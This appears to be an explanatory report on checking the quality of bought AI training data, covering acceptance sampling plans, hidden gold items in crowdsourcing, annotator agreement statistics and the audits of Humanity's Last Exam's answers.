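(The confidence interval needs a range because its sample size depends on the error rate that the buyer expects. The lower figure assumes the acceptable rate and the higher one the unacceptable rate.)

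Nearly every simulated inspection rejected CoNLL, whose error rate is above the unacceptable rate in both settings. In the strict setting, sequential sampling rejected it after about 92 checks, compared with 585 for the single plan, because frequent errors lead to an early decision. The strict results for IMDB were inconclusive because its error rate of 2.01 percent is in the middle of the indifference zone, and a single plan with 682 checks accepts it about half the time. In the relaxed setting, most inspections accepted IMDB. The exception was sequential sampling without a cap, which also needed 620 checks on average.

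The paper's main claim is that acceptance sampling can cut the number of checks by up to half while giving "the same statistical guarantees". The saving holds for batches that are clearly good or clearly bad. But the guarantees are different, because a confidence interval has a margin of error, while a sampling plan limits the risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one. The comparison also depends on the margins the researchers chose, 1 point in the strict setting and 2 in the relaxed one. For IMDB in the relaxed setting, the smaller confidence interval sample is 260, below the single plan's 305, and it also gives the buyer an estimate to show the vendor.

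### The chance that an accepted batch is good

The paper says that if a batch is accepted, its true error rate is below p_a with probability β. Read literally, this would mean that under the strict settings an accepted batch has only a 10 percent chance of being good. The two conditions instead set the chance of accepting a batch with a given error rate. The manual for the statistics program JMP (2026) likewise computes the chance of acceptance from an assumed defect rate.

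The chance that an accepted batch is good also depends on what the vendor usually delivers. If nine in ten of a vendor's batches have 1 percent errors and the rest have 3 percent, only about one in 180 of the batches that pass the 428-label plan will be bad, meaning that it has 3 percent errors. If nine in ten of another vendor's batches are bad, about 31 percent of those that pass the same plan will be bad. A buyer with a new vendor has no record to use, so it would have to guess how often the vendor delivers bad batches to calculate the chance that an accepted batch is good.

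### Errors that come in groups

Klie and colleagues assume that errors are independent, which they list as a limitation because a label can depend on the text, the image or the person who made it. The method does not need this assumption when the buyer draws single labels at random from a finished batch, because the chance of drawing a given number of errors is the same even if one confused worker made all the errors in the batch.

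Drawing labels in groups makes the test less reliable when errors cluster. Suppose the 1,000 labels come from 200 conversations with five comparisons each, and the 30 errors fill six whole conversations. If the buyer draws 86 whole conversations for convenience, which makes 430 labels, and still allows eight errors, the batch passes about 19 percent of the time instead of 5. A good batch is also more likely to fail. If it has ten errors in two conversations, it fails whenever both are in the sample, which happens 18 percent of the time. If the buyer drew labels singly, a batch with ten errors would almost never fail.

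The remedy is to count each group as one item. For CoNLL, the researchers treated a sentence as one item and called it wrong if it contained any error. A buyer who treats each conversation as one item has a batch of 200 and needs to check 145 conversations, or 725 labels, to keep the strict rates with a consumer's risk of 5 percent. Drawing single labels appears to take less work, but a checker may have to read most of a conversation to judge one comparison from it.

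### How dataset builders check their labels

The researchers proposed these methods after finding that dataset creators seldom used statistics to check their labels. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which involved human annotation or validation. Of the papers with human annotation, 18 percent reported an error rate, about half reported how often annotators agreed, and a third reported no estimate of quality.

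The papers reported 80 error rates, 64 of them from checking only part of the data. The median sample was 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Many authors had picked a round number. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, because 456 checks give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points when the true error rate is 5 percent.

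The survey's main cautionary example is TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations. Its makers checked 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7 percent. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and found 23.9 percent. Sample size can't explain the gap, although the survey uses the example to argue for larger samples. At a true rate of 23.9 percent, 300 random items would contain about 72 errors, and finding only 20 by chance is close to impossible. More likely, the two groups disagreed about what counted as an error, or the first checkers missed many. In either case, a larger sample would have given a similarly low estimate with a narrower interval.

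One researcher classified all 591 papers, and could record only what the papers mentioned. The researchers think the survey probably makes the field look better than it is, because it leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences. It covers published datasets, so it doesn't show how commercial buyers check their data.

Recent examples come closer to a sampling plan without quite being one. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark that relies on people's judgments of videos, inspects 20 percent of each batch and gives the whole batch to a different annotator if more than 10 percent of the inspected labels are wrong. This accept-or-reject rule is more reliable for larger batches. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, a batch of 100, with 20 labels inspected, passes about 18 percent of the time, while a batch of 1,000 would hardly ever pass. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training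 safety filters, has project leads re-check at least 15 of every 100 items and send corrections to the annotators, which serves more to train the annotators than to judge a batch.

Vendors have begun to sell the idea as well. DataForce's *Introducing QC Sampling for AI Training Data Quality* advertises a tool that calculates a sample size from a confidence level and a margin of error, then passes or fails the work against a quality threshold. If the tool only compares the sample's error rate with the threshold, a batch exactly at the threshold will pass about half the time. A buyer should ask the vendor how likely the tool is to pass a bad batch, because the margin of error doesn't measure this.

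ISO/IEC (2024) published a standard on data quality for machine learning, 5259-4, which has one clause on checking the quality of labelling results and another on revising them. The standard gives general approaches for organisations of any size. Europe has adopted it, and the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists its edition as valid from 2 June 2025.

China's national standards for generative AI go further and require labelling and sampling procedures for training data, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents. The standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, so a label that passes such a check may still break the developer's own instructions. The draft that CSET translated as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* sets requirements for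 verifying annotations, and China issued the final version in April 2025. CSET says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the rules as they rush to release new models.

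## Hidden items with known answers: CrowdFlower's quality system

A sampling plan is used to check labels after workers have made them, whereas hidden gold items, which have known answers, are used to test workers while they are still labelling. CrowdFlower, a San Francisco company that passed small online tasks to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and other marketplaces, relied on gold items in its quality system. Its staff described the system in two papers, in 2010 and 2011.

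### How the system worked

In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010), Le, Edmonds and colleagues ran the system on product searches from a large online retailer. Workers saw a query and a product and chose one of four labels: matching, not matching, off topic or spam. For the query "iphone", a phone matched and a phone case did not. The retailer's experts had already judged these results, and CrowdFlower took its gold from their judgments.

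Each worker began with 20 gold items and had to pass them to earn anything. After that, five more gold items came with every 20 ordinary ones. A worker who got one wrong saw the right answer and the reason for it, which helped honest people who had misread the instructions. The system used each worker's score on the gold items to estimate their accuracy on the rest. It warned workers whose scores were too low and blocked them if they did not improve. It kept collecting labels until each search result had five from workers in good standing. Of the 255 people who came to the task, 149 started the entry test and 116 passed it.

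Writing gold by hand takes experts a lot of time. Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011), in *Programmatic Gold*, automated much of the job. They started from items with well-established answers and used a program to introduce known errors into some of them. The errors copied mistakes that workers often made, so workers who made those mistakes got feedback on them. To apply this to preference data, a buyer could take a correct reply saying that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, change the year to 1859 in a copy, and ask workers which reply is better. Oleson's team reported better results with less effort spent managing workers.

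CrowdFlower later changed its name to Figure Eight, according to University of Sheffield course slides, and the data vendor Appen bought it in 2019. Appen still offers much the same system. According to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, workers first take a quiz made up entirely of test questions, then usually see one test question on each page of work. Appen recommends a minimum accuracy of 70 percent. If a worker falls below the minimum at any time, Appen removes them from the job and replaces all their answers with other people's, according to its *Quality Management*.

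### A pass mark of 14 out of 20

Suppose a worker labels 400 items with two possible answers each, and 20 of them are gold. The worker passes with at least 14 of the 20 right, which is Appen's 70 percent. If a worker is right with probability q on each gold item, the chance of passing is

the sum, from k = 14 to 20, of C(20, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) counts combinations, as before. Someone who guesses has a q of 0.5 and passes about 6 percent of the time. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time fails only about 0.2 percent of the time. Workers between the two are harder to sort:

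| Worker's true accuracy on gold | Passes with 14 of 20 | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 28 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 25% | 5% | 13% |
| 70% | 61% | 24% | 58% |
| 80% | 91% | 63% | 96% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Raising the mark to 16 removes most of the mediocre workers, but it also removes about one good worker in 23. Doubling the gold to 40 items sorts the very good from the very bad more reliably, but a worker whose accuracy is right at the mark still passes more than half the time. (The table assumes one count at the end. Appen's rule, which removes a worker whenever the running score drops too low, catches more guessers and also a few more good workers who are unlucky early on.)

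Twenty gold items are enough to catch guessers but give only a rough estimate of a worker's accuracy. A worker who gets 18 of the 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 68 to 99 percent, using the exact interval described earlier for error rates.

Workers also adjust their effort to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modelled a company that pays a bonus to workers who pass. If a worker's effort never changed, the variance in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the company added gold items. But a worker who knows about the test can ease off until they are only just likely enough to pass. The variance then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, so going from 25 to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. Liu's team suggests using from a few tens of gold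 items up to a hundred.

Even a well-run gold check leaves many errors in the data. Suppose 100 workers each label 400 items, 90 of them are right 90 percent of the time, and the other ten guess. Without gold, 14 percent of the labels are wrong. A gold check with a pass mark of 14 removes nearly all the guessers, but about 10 percent of the labels are still wrong because the good workers make mistakes that often. A buyer who applied a military sampling plan with an AQL of 1 percent would reject this batch. To reduce errors further, the buyer needs better instructions or better workers.

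### What a gold score measures

A gold score estimates how often a worker is right on items like the gold ones. Whoever writes gold tends to choose clear-cut items, because it is unfair to dock someone's pay over a close call. Suppose that 300 of a worker's 400 comparisons are clear and 100 are close, and that the worker gets 97 percent of the clear ones right and 65 percent of the close ones. The worker's real accuracy is 89 percent, but the gold, which is all clear, puts it at 97 percent. The buyer would expect about three errors in every 100 labels and get 11. (Someone who plants a few wrong labels can also score perfectly by answering everything else honestly.)

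Gold items with clear-cut answers have also become a weaker check because a worker can probably get most of them right by pasting them into a chatbot. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected crowd judgments of posts about well-being, used attention checks, told participants not to use AI and blocked known browser agents. Its researchers concede that no protocol fully rules out AI use.

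The mix of answers in the gold matters too. Le and colleagues noted that if workers come to believe that 80 percent of the answers are A, the dishonest ones will simply answer A every time. In their test set, 82.67 percent of the search results were "not matching". They gave five groups of workers gold with different mixes, without changing the work itself:

| "Not matching" share of the gold | Average accuracy of individual workers |
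|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% |
| 23.3% | 70.8% |
| 47.3% | 74.9% |
| 56% | 76.3% |
| 84% | 79.0% |

Individual workers did best when the mix of answers in the gold matched the mix in the real work. But even the best group scored 79 percent, less than the 82.67 percent it would have scored by answering "not matching" every time. When CrowdFlower took the majority vote of five workers on each result, the group whose gold answers were most evenly mixed did best, with 87.67 percent right against 85 percent for the group whose gold matched the work. The published percentages fit a test set of 600 results, which would make the gap 16 results. This is fairly weak evidence, because each mix was run only once, with 17 to 37 trained workers per group.

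An even mix of gold answers is better at catching workers who always give the same answer. If 84 percent of the gold is "not matching", someone who always clicks "not matching" has about a 97 percent chance of getting at least 14 of 20 right. If the share is 47.3 percent, the chance is about 3 percent. The drawback is that the raw score no longer predicts accuracy on the real work. The buyer can fix this by measuring accuracy on each answer separately and weighting the results by how common each answer is in the batch. For example, a worker who is right on 95 percent of "not matching" items and 60 percent of "matching" ones would score 77.5 percent on evenly split gold, but 88 percent on real work with four "not matching" items for every "matching" one.

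In preference data, the buyer can put the better reply first in half of the gold items. Length is easier to overlook. If the longer reply is the right answer in most of the gold items, the feedback teaches workers to prefer long replies, and the buyer then trains a model on labels that reflect that preference.

A worker who sees the same gold item twice may also remember the answer, especially if the system explained it the first time, and the item then tests only memory. Le and colleagues had run similar tasks for a year and knew that repeat workers could learn the gold, so for this experiment they used gold that had never appeared on a crowdsourcing platform. But the percentages they give suggest a pool of only 150 items, and a worker would have seen them all after about 520 ordinary results.

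*MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for sentiment and emotion, shows how quickly workers can use up a pool of gold texts. The researchers set aside about 400 texts as gold, gave workers an entry exam of 100 of them, and mixed 100 chosen at random into each later round. They told workers about their mistakes and threw out all the work of anyone whose score fell below 70 percent. If each draw came from the full 400, a worker who took the exam and did every round would already have seen about 25 of the 100 gold texts in the first round and 44 of the 100 in the second. One researcher had labelled all the gold alone, so the score partly measured agreement with that person's reading of emotion.

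A pool can be much smaller than this. Appen's rules allow a job with ten items per page to start with 13 test questions, ten of which are used in the entry quiz. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who share information can learn which items are gold. Buyers should therefore keep adding new gold and retiring the old, and programmatic gold makes that cheaper.

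### Who holds the answers

A vendor may report that its workers score 97 percent on gold items. If the vendor chose the items, stored the answers and calculated the score, the buyer is relying on the vendor's account of its own work. The figure can mislead even if no one is dishonest, for example if the vendor picked easy items, coached its workers on them, or left workers it had removed out of the score.

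Many arrangements give the buyer only partial control. *Statistics and fraud*, a guide from the data vendor micro1, advises the buyer's research team to work with the vendor on benchmark tasks. Experienced workers complete these tasks, and the vendor then uses them to test new workers. The buyer can make sure that the benchmarks are hard enough and follow its instructions, but the vendor still runs the test and knows which tasks are benchmarks and what the answers are.

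For an independent check, the buyer writes its own gold items and mixes them into the unlabelled work without telling the vendor which they are or what the answers are, so the vendor's staff handle them like everything else. When the batch comes back, the buyer automatically compares the labels on those items with its own answers. If the buyer seeds 300 gold items in an order of 100,000 and the vendor's claim of 97 percent accuracy is right, about nine will be labelled wrong. If 30 are wrong, either the vendor's gold items were easier than the buyer's, or the workers did better on the vendor's gold items than they usually do.

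Gold items held by the buyer give a good estimate of the batch's accuracy but a poor estimate of each worker's. If 250 people label 400 items each, 300 gold items come to about one per person. To apply the 14 of 20 mark to everyone, the buyer would need each person to label 20 gold items, or 5,000 gold labels in total. The buyer would also need to know who labelled each item, so the contract should require the vendor to attach a stable worker code to each label.

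A buyer with its own labelling platform can keep the test answers from the vendor and still score every worker. Appen's *Complete tasks in the UHRS platform* tells its workers that UHRS, which Microsoft runs, uses blind test questions, and that a low score can get them blocked from a task temporarily or permanently.

A buyer can hide items with known answers only when it supplies the items to be labelled. This is usually possible for comparisons, because the buyer's own model generates the replies. When a vendor's experts write the task, the worked solution or the grading criteria themselves, the buyer has no set of items in which to hide the test ones.

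### When there is no single right answer

Even careful people disagree on many preference comparisons. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgments about how AI agents handle private information, two annotators chose the same reply 78.1 percent of the time. If a buyer used one careful person's choices as the gold answers, an equally careful worker who matched them 78 percent of the time would fail the 14-of-20 test about 13 percent of the time.

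One solution is to use only comparisons that have a clear answer. Liu and colleagues argue that gold should have certain answers and look like the ordinary items. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. In most of the six preference datasets they used, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90 percent of the top tenth of pairs. Since some answers are still wrong, they suggest that experts also check the chosen pairs. Experts are also needed because a reward model can be confidently wrong in the same ways as the workers, for example by favouring long replies.

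Liu's team tested this on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a research platform. Each person judged nine pairs, of which two were gold, and earned a bonus for getting both right. Half the people got gold chosen by the reward model, and the other half got the same two pairs with an added line telling them which reply to pick. With the reward model's gold, people who passed were right on 92.2 percent of the other seven pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1 percent. With the instructed gold, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. The reward model's gold therefore separated good workers from bad somewhat better, but only by about four percentage points, or less than a third of one pair per person. The researchers had chosen the other seven pairs to be clear as well, so the experiment does not show how well either kind of gold predicts accuracy on pairs that are hard to judge.

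Explicit checks are still common. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* put three in every 30 posts, each telling the participant which label to choose, and excluded anyone who failed two. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gave workers a request with four replies, only one of them relevant. These tests made up 9.4 percent of the tasks in a ten-task training phase, or roughly one per worker, which is too few to judge any individual. The study removed workers who failed twice, and also held back each group of 500 until the group had passed 85 percent of its tests. Someone clicking at random would pass a quarter of the time, so a group could meet that bar with one in five members doing so.

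Where opinions legitimately differ, a buyer can accept a range of answers. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own output, had a separate team of experts rate a subset of items three times. The researchers counted a worker's rating as accurate if it fell within the range of the expert ratings. This is fairer to careful workers, but it also makes it easier for careless ones to pass. If the experts gave 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, a person clicking at random would be counted as accurate 60 percent of the time. The study therefore also used items written to deserve low ratings, which are similar to programmatic gold but made by hand. The researchers removed workers who repeatedly failed these items and had others redo their work.

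Repeated items can also count against careful workers, because even sincere people are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that identical content in the PRISM preference dataset received ratings from one end of the scale to the other. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated some images again after six months. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, though most of the changes were by a single point. A buyer who required high consistency would reject workers like this one.

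Gold items still help with expert work when the answer is a fact. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, from the medical software company Qure.ai, describes audio labelling in batches of 30 clips, three of them gold. The company had only a few annotators, who might share a mistake, so it couldn't rely on agreement between them. Each annotator may do at most two batches a day, so getting through 21 gold clips takes at least three and a half days.

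Grading criteria rarely have a known answer, so experts review each other's work instead. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of medical consultations, had three experts vote on every proposed criterion and kept those with at least two votes. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had a second physician review each of its 2,500 cases, and senior clinicians then audited about a fifth of the cases that remained after screening. These methods can remove bad criteria, but they don't give each worker a score, so a buyer can't use them to set a pass mark.

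Some developers use AI models to find doubtful labels. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), a clinician and three models separately judged whether an answer met each criterion. When at least two models disagreed with the clinician, the clinician reviewed the criterion again and made the final decision. This can catch slips, but not mistakes that the models share with the clinician. Models can do this checking reasonably well. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) checked 3,000 judgments from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). If physicians disagree this often, one physician's verdict is not a reliable answer key.

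## Re-annotation by trusted raters: the two audits of Humanity's Last Exam

A gold item works only if someone already knows the right answer. When nobody does, the buyer can have trusted raters re-annotate the data. Companies rarely publish such checks on data they have bought. The best public example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing language models, which both its makers and outsiders have re-checked.

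Humanity's Last Exam is a test rather than training data, but like data buyers, its makers offered outside experts money for questions and had to decide which ones to accept. In 2025 an outside audit found that about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry answers conflicted with published research. The makers then reviewed similar questions themselves and put the figure at about 18 percent.

### How the makers collected and reviewed the questions

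The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI built the exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the process. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made anyone with an accepted question a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Each question came with a short answer and a written solution.

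Humanity's Last Exam considered only questions that several leading language models had answered incorrectly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their own fields. In the first round, one to three reviewers helped the author improve each question, and about 6,000 questions went through to the second, where organisers and reviewers approved the good ones. The final exam has 2,500 public questions, and the organisers keep a further set private.

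*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. Few questions that are too hard for specialists in other fields and for every leading model can be worked through in that time, so an approval often meant only that the question and its solution looked sound.

The difficulty test also let wrong answers through. It removed questions that models answered correctly, but when the contributor's answer was wrong, a correct model answer counted as a failure and the question passed. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 4 percent had wrong answers. If all 2,800 of those passed, they would make up more than a fifth of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. In *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, Ríos (2025) also traces the errors to how the organisers selected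 questions. Buyers of training data should expect the same effect whenever they pay for tasks that their current model gets wrong.

The organisers also looked for errors by running a public bug bounty, which invited readers to report faulty questions, and by having students at leading US universities solve a sample in full. If a student flagged an error, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the bounty ended on 21 March 2025 and the final public set dates from 3 April, so the later audits examined questions that had already been through this cleaning.

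### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, published its audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It used its own agent, Crow, to compare the answers with the literature, and brought in independent experts. Ríos reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one read the question.

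The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure in its title and describes the method as human review combined with AI analysis. It does not report how many verdicts rest mainly on the agent, which matters because an agent can misread a paper or miss the relevant one. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors. However, anyone who doubts a verdict based on a published paper can read the paper.

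The defect rate is 30 percent if only contradicted answers count as defects, and 50 percent if nuanced answers count too.

### The organisers' own review

The organisers, Phan and colleagues, responded in a revised version of their paper. They report two audits of 200 questions each and estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the public answers. For a subset of questions about biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18 percent, based on several reviewers reaching a joint verdict on each question. It would rise to 25 percent if a single dissenting expert were enough to count a question as faulty.

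| Check | Questions | Checkers | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only, chemistry and biology | Crow and independent experts | Published papers contradict the answer | about 29% |
| Organisers | Two rounds of 200, whole exam | Experts | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Several experts per question | Joint verdict against the answer | about 18% |
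| Organisers, stricter count | Same subset | Same experts | Any one expert disagrees | 25% |

Most of the gap between 18 and 29 percent therefore comes from the rule for combining opinions. The organisers' 15.4 percent covers every subject, including mathematics, which makes up 41 percent of the exam, so it is not comparable with FutureHouse's figure. Sampling error matters less, because the margin for a sample of 200 is about 5 points, too small to explain the difference between 29 and 15 percent.

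Phan and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference depends on what a checker knows. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. Some contributors based their questions on hands-on research experience, which a literature search would not turn up. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that was correct without qualification.

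These are fair points against relying on one reviewer with a search tool, but they are a weaker defence of the questions. The organisers promise that each question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If experts need an obscure paper or laboratory experience to confirm an answer, the question may be correct and still not meet that standard. The organisers also let question writers help settle disputes over their own questions, which probably kept some bad questions in the set as well as good ones.

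### A third check, of all 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, re-checked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately, several AI models tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

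The 73 percent figure overstates how much of the exam is faulty, because many of the corrections affect only the written solution, which is not scored. Test results in the same paper allow a rough estimate of how many affect the question or the answer. Correcting those raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 29.9 points on the corrected questions and by 7.8 points on the whole exam. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected ones make up 7.8 ÷ 29.9, or about 26 percent, of the text-only exam. The same calculation gives 26 percent for four of the other six models in the comparison, and 24 and 29 percent for the remaining two.

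That is well above the organisers' 15.4 percent, and some of the uncertain questions are presumably wrong too. But some of the 26 percent are formatting faults in the question, which an expert might ignore. The higher scores are also weaker evidence for the corrections than they look, because Zhai and colleagues used models to pick out suspicious answers and suggest repairs. The corrected answers would therefore tend to move towards the models' answers even if the models were wrong.

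### How often careful people agree

Developers have measured agreement on preference comparisons since the early work on RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to choose the better of two summaries. They trained the workers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often their choices matched the researchers'. Workers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 percent of the time.

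Later figures are similar or lower. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that OpenAI's workers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and that a separate group who had produced no training data agreed about 77 percent of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found about 63 percent agreement between researchers and crowd workers. The 78.1 percent in *PrivacyAlign* is from 2026. The tasks differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the teams, but all are well below the 99 percent implied by an acceptance quality limit of 1 percent.

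Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that people make mistakes independently. Two researchers who are each right with probability r then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². If they agree 73 percent of the time, r is about 84 percent. Workers who agree with these researchers 77 percent of the time must then be right about 90 percent of the time. In this simple model, the researchers are slightly less accurate than the workers they were checking, although the margins of error are wide enough that the two groups could be equally accurate.

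Under these assumptions, if a buyer had one researcher re-annotate the workers' labels and counted every disagreement as a defect, the buyer would report a 23 percent error rate when the true rate was 10 percent. The other 13 percentage points would come from the researcher's own mistakes.

Many papers report agreement as kappa or a similar statistic that corrects for chance agreement, which can mislead a buyer looking for rare defects. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts looked for flaws in 85 exam questions, and for some rare or subjective flaws kappa was low or negative even though the experts usually agreed. When nearly every item is good, two checkers who passed nearly everything without looking would almost always agree, so agreement on good items adds little to kappa.

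A raw percentage can also overstate agreement. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92 percent of multiple-choice questions about research papers, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was only 0.34. When three experts answer a yes-or-no question, at least two must agree, so "two of three agreed" can carry almost no information.

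### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Agreement does not say which side is wrong. For that a buyer needs to know how good the checker is, in two respects: the share of wrong labels the checker catches (s) and the share of correct labels the checker flags by mistake (f). If the true error rate is e, the share of labels that the checker flags is

flagged = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Suppose 2 percent of the labels in a batch are wrong, and a checker catches 80 percent of those errors but also flags 3 percent of the good labels. The checker correctly flags 1.6 percent of the batch (0.02 × 0.80) and wrongly flags 2.9 percent (0.98 × 0.03), for a total of about 4.5 percent. About two thirds of the flags are wrong, because there are 49 good labels for every bad one and even a small false-alarm rate produces many false flags.

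Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

e = (flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here that is (0.0454 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or 2 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction needs accurate values of s and f, and at low error rates it is very sensitive to f. If the true false-alarm rate is 3 percent but the buyer believes it is 2, the corrected estimate becomes 3.3 percent; if the buyer believes it is 4, the estimate falls to 0.7 percent. The buyer can test checkers on labels it already knows to be right or wrong, including some with deliberate errors, as CrowdFlower did with its workers. But a checker who flags 6 of 200 known-good labels might have a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent, and that range alone moves the corrected estimate from above 4 percent to below zero.

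The correction also widens the margin of error from sampling. With 500 labels checked and 4.5 percent flagged, the margin is about 1.8 points. Dividing by 0.77 raises it to 2.4 points, so the buyer cannot distinguish a 2 percent error rate from none.

Some checkers are too inaccurate for any correction to help. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* tested an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, against the consensus of two audiologists on 80 answers to questions involving images. The judge caught 19 of the 26 answers with critical errors, or 73 percent. It also flagged 34 of the other 54, or 63 percent, so the 73 percent alone would mislead a buyer about its usefulness. The divisor s − f, the difference between these two rates, is only 0.10, so the correction magnifies any chance variation in the flagged rate about tenfold.

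Removing false alarms is usually better than estimating how many there are. If one person checks 500 labels from the batch with 2 percent errors, they will flag about 23, of which about 8 are really wrong. If every flag counted as an error, the military plan that allows 10 errors in 500 would reject this batch more than 99 percent of the time. If a better-informed colleague examines the 23 and throws out the false alarms, the batch passes about 82 percent of the time. A perfect checker would pass it 58 percent of the time, because they would also catch the errors that the first person missed.

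Having two people check every label allows several counting rules. The table assumes that both have the same skill as before and make mistakes independently:

| When a label counts as wrong | Errors caught | Good labels flagged | Flagged in a batch with 2% errors | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker says so | 80% | 3% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Either of two says so | 96% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 75% |
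| Both of two say so | 64% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6% |
| Two check, a third decides splits | 90% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 13% |

The either-of-two and both-of-two rows, like the organisers' 25 and 18 percent, count the same reviewers' judgements in different ways. Having a third person settle splits works best here and adds little work, since two checkers of this quality would disagree on only about 32 of 500 labels. It works less well if the two share a misconception, because the third person never sees the labels that both get wrong.

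### Blind checks, second opinions and written reasons

Since the delivered label can sway checkers, they should answer before seeing it and should not know which vendor or worker produced it. For preference comparisons this takes almost no extra work, because the buyer only has to hide the recorded choice and shuffle the order of the two replies. For a hard question it can take hours, since solving a problem takes far longer than reading a solution. For Humanity's Last Exam, students solved only a sample of the questions in full.

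Phan and colleagues' example of the decades-old paper shows a drawback of blind checking. A checker who has never heard of the paper will give the wrong answer and flag a correct label. A buyer can get round this by recording the checker's blind answer, then showing them the delivered label and its supporting reasons. The checker may change their mind, but the buyer keeps both verdicts on file. If checkers often switch to the vendor's answer, someone should check whether the reasons were good or merely persuasive.

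Disputed items should get a second opinion from someone who has not discussed them with the first checker. In *Simplifying software compliance*, three legal experts assessed compliance documents drafted by AI. Two of them agreed more than chance would explain, and the paper suggests this might be because they had worked together before. That explanation is a guess about two people, but a team that has argued over the same cases for months probably does share mistakes. The vendor can give evidence in a dispute, but the buyer should decide it. The second reviewer should also get a small random sample of the items on which everyone agreed, so that they cannot assume every item is suspect.

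The buyer should also record a reason for each verdict. The records for *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a set of mathematical problems about wireless communication, contain 9,222 scores from five specialists on 5,205 candidate problems, but no reasons. In 168 cases, the same specialist had scored the same problem more than once, and in 74 of those the scores conflicted. The makers concede that the raters' disagreements cannot be explained from the records, so nobody can tell whether a low score meant a wrong answer, an unclear question or a mistake by the rater.

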